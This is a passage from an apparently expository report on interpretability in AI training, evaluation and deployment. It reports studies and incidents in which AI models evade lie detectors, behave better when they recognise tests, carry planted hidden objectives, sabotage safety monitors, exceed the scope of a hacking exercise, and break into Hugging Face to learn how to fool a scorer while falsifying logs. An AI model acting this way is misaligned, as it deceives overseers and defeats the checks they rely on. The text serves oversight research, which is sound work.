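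The probes read a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. If they had read the model being trained, it could have received more reward by rearranging its activations while still making things up. With a frozen copy, it has to change its text to get more reward. It could still learn to write false claims that the probes score as true, so researchers must check the claims against the facts to show that the training worked. They can do this for hallucination by looking up the answers, but there is no comparable way to check whether a model has a hidden aim.

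Cundy and Gleave studied a more adversarial case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). A detector that read the model's activations determined which answers would get careful scrutiny during training. In some settings the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. It learned to be honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training strongly penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour. A high detection rate corresponds to a high $q$ in the inequality above, while the penalty makes it harder for training to reach a hiding strategy that the original model rarely used. When the model learned from a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because the model had fewer chances to discover what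 the detector missed.

These conditions explain much of the apparent conflict. In Google's run, more than a tenth of the cheating was already silent, so training only had to make an existing behavior more common. In the hallucination study, the signal came from something the model couldn't alter, and researchers could check the result independently. Developers can't infer from either finding what would happen if they trained a much more capable model against a deception probe for months.

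In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda argues for this research but doesn't know whether using internals in training would do more good than harm in the most advanced models. Nanda thinks the immediate risk is low because the approach would be very awkward to add to current training systems. A commenter on the post adds that developers have long used *reward models*, networks that score answers, and that a reward model is in effect a probe on a network's last layer. Their use has caused no obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model normally scores the answer using a separate network, so this precedent supports using a frozen copy more than it supports training a model against its own activations.

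A critic in the same discussion raises the main objection, which is that developers need interpretability as a held-out test of whether a model is aligned. Amodei gives it the same role. The critic is particularly concerned that Goodfire might take money to help leading AI companies train on internals. In *Intentional design*, Goodfire compares current training to an expensive lottery ticket and argues that interpretability would let developers choose what a model learns instead of training it first and evaluating it afterwards. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though its complaint that current training relies on guesswork is fair.

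Goodfire plans to split each training update into components with recognisable meanings and apply only the wanted ones. Satya Benson points out in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) that this differs from penalising a detected thought, but doesn't know whether the difference is enough. It would be enough if people could identify every component correctly. As long as they can't, unwanted behaviour can still develop through the components nobody understands.

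Developers can't keep a detector completely separate from training unless they ignore what it finds. Anthropic never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, but it sometimes fixed training problems that its probes had revealed. This puts much less pressure on a model to evade the probes than training on their scores would. Even if developers discarded every training run that a probe flagged, they would still let through any bad models it happened to miss, but they wouldn't teach a model to evade it, as reinforcement learning against the probe could over millions of episodes.

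Developers who train on an internal signal should keep a second detector of a different kind out of training, along with a direct measure of the behaviour. In Google's run, the features of the solutions provided this check, showing that cheating increased as mentions of it declined. If the trained signal improves and the reserved measures don't, the model is probably learning to evade detection, and the developers can still return to an earlier copy.

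## Interpretability in evaluation before release

The model's weights are fixed after training, so evaluators can repeat an experiment on the same model. But they can't change the model as its trainers could. They have to advise the developer whether to release it, restrict it or withhold it, and most of their evidence comes from tests.

A capable model can often tell a test from real work. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers.

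On a safety test, the same recognition could hide misbehaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the tests, misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it does, and misbehaves at rate $m_0$ when it doesn't. Evaluators observe

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

but a bank that rents the model cares mostly about $m_0$, since its payments are not a test. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then $m_0 = m/(1-a)$. Misbehaviour in 2% of test runs would mean 3.3% in real use if the model recognises 40% of tests, and 20% if it recognises 90%.

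Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Reading its chain of thought is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Opus 4.6 also disclosed less than its predecessor when researchers told it to carry out a secret side task. Its reasoning mentioned the task in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

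### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

Anthropic tried to measure the change in behaviour directly for the Opus 4.6 system card, the report it published with the model in February 2026. Researchers made steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, much like persona vectors. In the most important pair, one prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as talking with a user. They made three more vectors of this kind, and several control vectors from pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

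They then subtracted each vector from the activations at every layer during the model's safety tests. They scaled each vector to a tenth of the typical size of an activation, about the most they could subtract before the model's output became strange.

Subtracting the first vector made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and misbehave more in an automated audit, in which another AI model tested it in many scenarios. Anthropic calls the increase in misbehavior modest. With the vector subtracted, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than the unmodified Sonnet 4.5. The model mainly became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably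 not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

Results on other tests hardly changed. The model still almost never blackmailed anyone, framed anyone for a crime or sabotaged research in scenarios that tempted it to. Its scores on biology questions also stayed the same, so they gave no sign that it had been underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic leaves open two explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be one of the ways it recognises a harmful request. In that case, it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and steering would make it look more dangerous than it is.

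The near-zero results are also less reassuring because steering didn't fully remove the model's awareness of being tested. A model that still recognises the blackmail scenario as a test may refuse for that reason. Researchers checked for this awareness in the blackmail scenario using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering nearly eliminated mentions of a test, but unspoken awareness fell substantially from a very high level and remained fairly common.

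### Turning activations into sentences

An oracle answers the question that a researcher puts to it, and the question may suggest the answer. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic also used to study grader awareness during training, gets no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

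$$\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

on average over many activations, where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable, so two copies of a model could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on short summaries, generated by another model, of what a language model might be attending to at that point in a text. This keeps the descriptions in English but also makes them sound like plausible accounts of a model's thinking from the start, whether or not they are faithful, so the checks matter more than usual.

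One check was whether the descriptions carried information in a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the output. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model by the difference. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but only about half of the attempts produced the intended rhyme, and some endings were odd.

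The descriptions did worst on factual detail and were more often right about broad themes. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than claims that appeared once. These error rates cover only claims about the text, because there is no record of a model's beliefs to check the other claims against.

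Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions of evaluation awareness indirectly, by changing things that ought to make the model more or less suspicious and checking whether the descriptions changed to match. Steering the model towards the idea of a test increased the awareness the tool detected, and steering away reduced it. Rewriting test questions to sound like messages from real users reduced detected awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within the noise.

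*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* then applied the tool to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript as in the study of grader awareness. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed evaluation awareness, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share of transcripts showing awareness was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on real conversations.

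The 5% line is rough because it comes from 50 real coding sessions. The tool flagged two of them, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, so an evaluation just above the line may not differ from ordinary work. However, both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were at least on the right subject.

The tool can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model had stated, because the 50 tokens it examined, out of several thousand, usually did not include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare evaluations, not to estimate the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

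These figures also favour the more worrying of the two explanations for the steering result, that the model is somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. The real traffic included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, and the tool detected little test awareness there too. If Opus 4.6 rarely shows this awareness when a real person asks for something harmful, its refusals of such requests can't depend on it.

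The tool was most convincing outside of tests, when it suggested a cause for a fault that people could confirm in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the tool's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

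Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every activation in a long transcript would be impractical, and evaluators have to choose which parts to examine.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April. The blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports a similar result. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of tests, cooperation with misuse rose and deception rose slightly. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, adds that Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a change in their wording. The number of such comments can therefore rise without much change in what the model recognises.

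Interpretability results helped explain misbehaviour that tests of Mythos 5 had already found. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its internals showed it was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. If that is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough to prevent such actions. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

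By November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, it was using model internals to review its automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the shares of transcripts that scored at least 6.

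| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed, or by how much. The formula above gives a rough limit. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, its true rate of misbehaviour would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75 times the rate in the audit. That would be tolerable for most purposes. But it assumes that the judge missed nothing and that the recognised scenarios were otherwise like the rest. The most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and they are the ones in which misbehaviour would matter most.

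An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be much larger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. On the previous model, Fable 5.1, it made little difference (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work tentative. It used one very obvious trap, and the model may have treated the line as a hint to behave. Still, the experiment produced the kind of figure that cheema wanted from Anthropic, and it didn't require access to the model's activations.

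OpenAI has also studied the problem by reading its models' chain of thought. Working with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, it reported in 2025 that its models took fewer covert actions when their chain of thought showed that they recognised a test than when it didn't. This method detects a model's suspicion only if the model writes it down. The activation classifiers described in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card do examine a model's internals, but OpenAI uses them to block misuse of a released model, not to decide whether to release it.

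### The search for a planted objective

Researchers have used fault injection to test whether such audits work. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. They first trained it on invented research documents that listed 52 such errors, including scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower when they tell people to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

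Four teams who didn't know any of this then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to reveal it. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The result fits the view that access matters, but it is weak evidence by itself. If access made no difference and one of the four teams had to fail, there was a 25% chance it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which was more useful.

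Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the same kind of task and varied the tools to compare their effects. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the model's objective without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described in the autoencoder's output as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a grader, which was the idea the agents needed to discover.

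Searching the training data was also very effective if the agent knew where to look. Agents that could search only the pre-training data usually found the invented documents quickly, and the autoencoder did not help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed that the fault came from post-training and spent their time there, but the autoencoder helped them.

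The comparison somewhat favours the new tool. The researchers applied it at the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. At a later layer, the descriptions still mentioned individual biases but no longer mentioned reward models. Auditors of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, because they thought the original rules gave it too little credit. The tool helped agents explain the odd behaviours, but it didn't help them find significantly more of them.

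Auditors did worse in a harder auditing game, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues reported in late 2025. One team trained models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably tell them from harmless models. Probes on activations looked promising but raised false alarms.

### Three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They started from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make a saboteur, they instructed the model to sabotage that work, recorded what it did, removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records, and trained the model on the edited records. They made three saboteurs in slightly different ways and added two benign models for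 comparison.

An automated agent tested the models with about 700 different starting instructions. Bowman, who plays the same role in real audits, had two hours to study the results. Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The chance of getting all five right by tossing a coin for each is 1 in 32.

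Some of the evidence was obvious once a person saw it. One model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns that the monitor used to detect deception. Another wrote in its reasoning that a request might be a test, and that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later.

The agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this information when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary, partly because the benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The human auditor found the other two by reading the worst transcripts.

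Three successes in three attempts say little about how often the audit would succeed. If it catches a saboteur with probability $p$, the chance of three catches in a row is $p^3$, and

$$p^3=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.37$$

so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an audit that misses nearly two saboteurs in three. With a catch rate of 37%, and the 5% false-alarm rate assumed for the bank's audit, a clean result would reduce a 10% chance of a hidden aim only to about 6.9%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain, since correctly clearing two benign models is compatible with a rate as high as 78%.

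Testing more saboteurs would narrow these ranges but would not fix a more serious problem, which is that nobody had trained these models to hide from an audit. One was caught discussing its "hidden goal" in writing. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would probably catch a current model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They list models that hide their aims, or behave well when they notice a test, as future work.

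The audit relied on the model's behaviour, so its success is not evidence that interpretability is useful. Together, the audit and the hidden-objective experiments give some idea of when examining a model's internals helps.

| Fault | Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, which the model conceals | Three teams of people | Weights and training data | All found it |
| | One team of people | Conversation | Did not find it |
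| | AI agents | Conversation and natural language autoencoder | Could find it |
| | AI agents | Conversation and general sparse autoencoder | No reliable benefit |
| Sabotage, which the model does not conceal | A person with an AI agent | Conversation | Caught three of three |
| | An AI agent | Conversation | Caught one of three |

A careful person can sometimes find a model's fault just by reading transcripts, if the model doesn't hide it. If the model does hide it, access to the model's internals or training data seems to help a lot. However, that finding comes from a single objective planted in models much weaker than current ones.

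### Effects on release, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 after the steering experiment. In the system card, it acknowledges increases in some kinds of misbehaviour but concludes that none affected the release decision. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of the model that it did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. This did not prevent the release either. The documented benefits of interpretability at this stage are smaller, such as tracing the replies in Russian to faulty data.

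Events after release have had more influence on Anthropic's published judgement of risk. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk to "low" because of incidents like these in cybersecurity evaluations.

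The incident also suggests that evaluation awareness can make a model behave worse, whereas the formula at the start of this section is based on the assumption that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. A model that mistakes real computers for part of an exercise might do harm because it thinks nobody can get hurt. An evaluator who only checks for better behaviour under observation would miss this.

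Nobody outside Anthropic knows what finding would have stopped a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that such ratings are "a function of vibes". Anthropic could answer this by committing to a threshold before it runs the experiment. For example, it could promise more testing if suppressing evaluation awareness raises the rate of serious misbehaviour by half. In its August risk report, Anthropic does list as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

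Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the interpretability findings. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model's answers and visible reasoning, along with benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It assessed how well the model could do AI research, not whether it was aligned, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Mythos 5.2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the case about alignment, but only from the company's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about giving independent evaluators more access.

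Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to a model's internals, including the ability to steer it during alignment tests, because otherwise governments and other outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. The argument is persuasive for evaluation awareness. An outsider who can only converse with a model can add a line about a benchmark to the prompt, as peralice did, and see whether the model behaves better. Removing the model's existing suspicion that it is being tested requires access to its activations.

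Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and several autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can check the method but not its results on Claude. A bank choosing between providers could reasonably ask each for the rate of misbehaviour with and without steering, and for the name of someone outside the company who has repeated the measurement.

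## Explanations of systems in use

Once the bank is using a model, its loan officers and customers are the people who most often need explanations. A loan officer with 40 applications to get through sees a score and perhaps a few reasons for it. The officer is rarely an expert on models and has a few minutes to decide about each output. If the bank rents the model, its staff can't read the model's activations or retrain it.

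An explanation can have all five of EASA's attributes of a good operational explanation and still not improve anyone's decisions. It should be judged by whether people rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) call appropriate reliance in *Think Before You Accept*. The more common worry is overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities.

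Suppose a system is right in a share $c$ of cases, and people accept its right answers at rate $r$ and its wrong answers at rate $w$. The share of sound judgements is

$$c\,r+(1-c)(1-w)$$

An explanation that makes people accept every answer ten percentage points more often, right or wrong, changes this share by $10(2c-1)$ points. The share rises by eight points if the system is right 90% of the time and falls by two points if it is right 40% of the time. People are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in either case, so an experiment has to include wrong answers and report $r$ and $w$ separately.

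### Heatmaps and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published such an experiment in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Participants saw two cases without AI and six with a model's estimates. The model was reasonably accurate in three of those six cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. About half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had most influenced the model.

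Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Estimate only | Estimate and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Replacing the accurate model with a biased one lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 14 points. Adding heatmaps to the biased models raised it by about two points, but this gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

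The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps contained evidence of this bias because they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A heatmap marks a location but doesn't show what the model found there, so clinicians had to work out that the highlighted bones indicated age, and then that age was a poor reason for the diagnosis.

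An explanation can be easier to judge when it names the inputs the model used. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. A doctor who saw "priest's visit" among the reasons could discount the prediction without training in machine learning.

Even so, naming the inputs doesn't always help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified cases with a simple model's advice. On tabular data, people who saw which inputs mattered did worse than the control group, while people who saw similar past cases did better. On short texts, both groups did better than the control group, and those who saw similar cases again did best. The bank's data are tabular, so showing an officer two comparable past applicants and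 whether they repaid might work better than listing Shapley values.

When a model is sound, explaining its predictions seems to add little to users' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from the saliency map was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. The explanations did increase trust and confidence, so a hospital that surveyed its staff instead of measuring their diagnostic accuracy would have judged them a success.

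### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which should be easier to judge than a heatmap. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high-school graduates, using science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each.

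| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgements correct (%) | Explanations rated helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of it | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

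In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with no explanation, but left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This doesn't quite support the study's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People also rated it highest for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

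The two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7.3 points. But with 25 people judging four wrong answers each, the standard error of that difference is about seven points even if every judgement was independent. The result needs repeating with a larger group.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

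*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) similarly found that people rated one form of explanation as more useful but did not judge the model's answers more accurately with it. Eighty people checked a model's solutions to four mathematical word problems, two of which it had got wrong. Some saw an ordinary chain of thought, and others saw reasoning divided into self-contained steps with links between them. Those who saw the structured reasoning rated the system as more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for the other group, but this difference in accuracy was not significant. Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured reasoning, which was about three times as long, may have cancelled out its benefits.

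Radiologists seemed to gain more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists assessed 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more than the group with the plain diagnosis.

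Spitzer and colleagues think that GPT-4's written reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Radiologists who read the reasoning did better than those who saw a list of diagnoses. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, while those given the list followed GPT-4's first choice in 63–80% of the cases where it was wrong. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones 25–31% of the time. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning (16 of 20 instead of 15), so that group received slightly better advice. In the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant effect.

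The radiologists also seem not to have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors. The study used groups of 23 to 30 people and an old model, so it is stronger evidence against ranked lists than for chains of thought.

None of these experiments shows that users can tell whether the reasons are faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

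### Designs that reduce overreliance

Accepting advice is usually much less work than checking it. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants return a long list of suggestions with a single prompt to apply them all. Users can accept everything with one click, but to accept only some they must judge each suggestion. Fluent, confident prose adds to the problem by making wrong suggestions look right.

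*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies into those that help users understand the system, including explanations, and those that make users weigh the evidence themselves. Tao and colleagues tested a remedy of the second kind on 129 university students. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

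Requiring students to write reasons cut their acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Their acceptance of sound ones rose from 81% to 86%, so general suspicion doesn't explain the drop. By the formula above, the share of sound judgements rose from 58% to 72.5%, a larger improvement than any explanation produced in the study by Palod and colleagues, though the tasks were very different.

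The method takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five. Many of the reasons were uninformative, such as "worth adding", and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. The requirement may have worked mainly by slowing people down. Loan officers who had to write reasons all day would probably develop stock phrases within weeks. The bank could limit this by asking for reasons only when a score is close to the cut-off.

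Other designs delay the AI's advice or show it only when the user asks, which Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 made people more selective. Telling people how uncertain the system is can also reduce their reliance on it, according to research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Palod and colleagues cite two more studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources, or inconsistencies in the answer, reduced reliance on wrong ones. Bo and colleagues tested several remedies that reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, a failure that a bank would miss if it measured only how often its officers accepted bad scores.

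### Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, investigators have to explain what a system did, often from incomplete records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of why they did it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

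The investigation had two main sources. One was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had left on an unsanctioned message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. It later supplied a broader set from agents that had used the board, and METR concluded that about 700 of these roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

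METR checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. It estimates that the transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but include only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

METR infers that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal its answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They could already produce the answers by other means, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. Stealing the answers would therefore have gained them little, while understanding the scorer might have helped them fool it. The agents' chains of thought support this inference. They also show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and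 joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

The belief about the scorer was false, since OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator who knew how the test really worked, but had transcripts of only the actions and not the chains of thought, would have struggled to make sense of the attack.

In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), an agent made the log show a different action from the one it took. Every case METR found was an obvious small test, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their chains of thought, so the evidence about their motives is somewhat more reliable than the evidence about their actions.

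The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found that the model made mistakes and often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed if it were.

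Investigators couldn't experiment on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. With access, they could have tested the inferred motive directly by telling fresh copies that the scorer never reads transcripts and seeing whether they still joined in. Without that test, the evidence for the motive is limited to what the agents wrote and what they stood to gain.

METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

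The bank has far fewer records, but its payments agent could present the same difficulty. EASA asks for recordings that survive a crash. The bank should also keep its agent's recordings where the agent cannot alter them.

### Monitoring by the organisation that uses the model

Between incidents, an organisation can monitor a model for signs that it is becoming less reliable. Any deployer can track inputs, outputs and complaints. Monitoring the model's internals requires access to its activations, as misuse probes do, so the deployer usually has to run the model itself.

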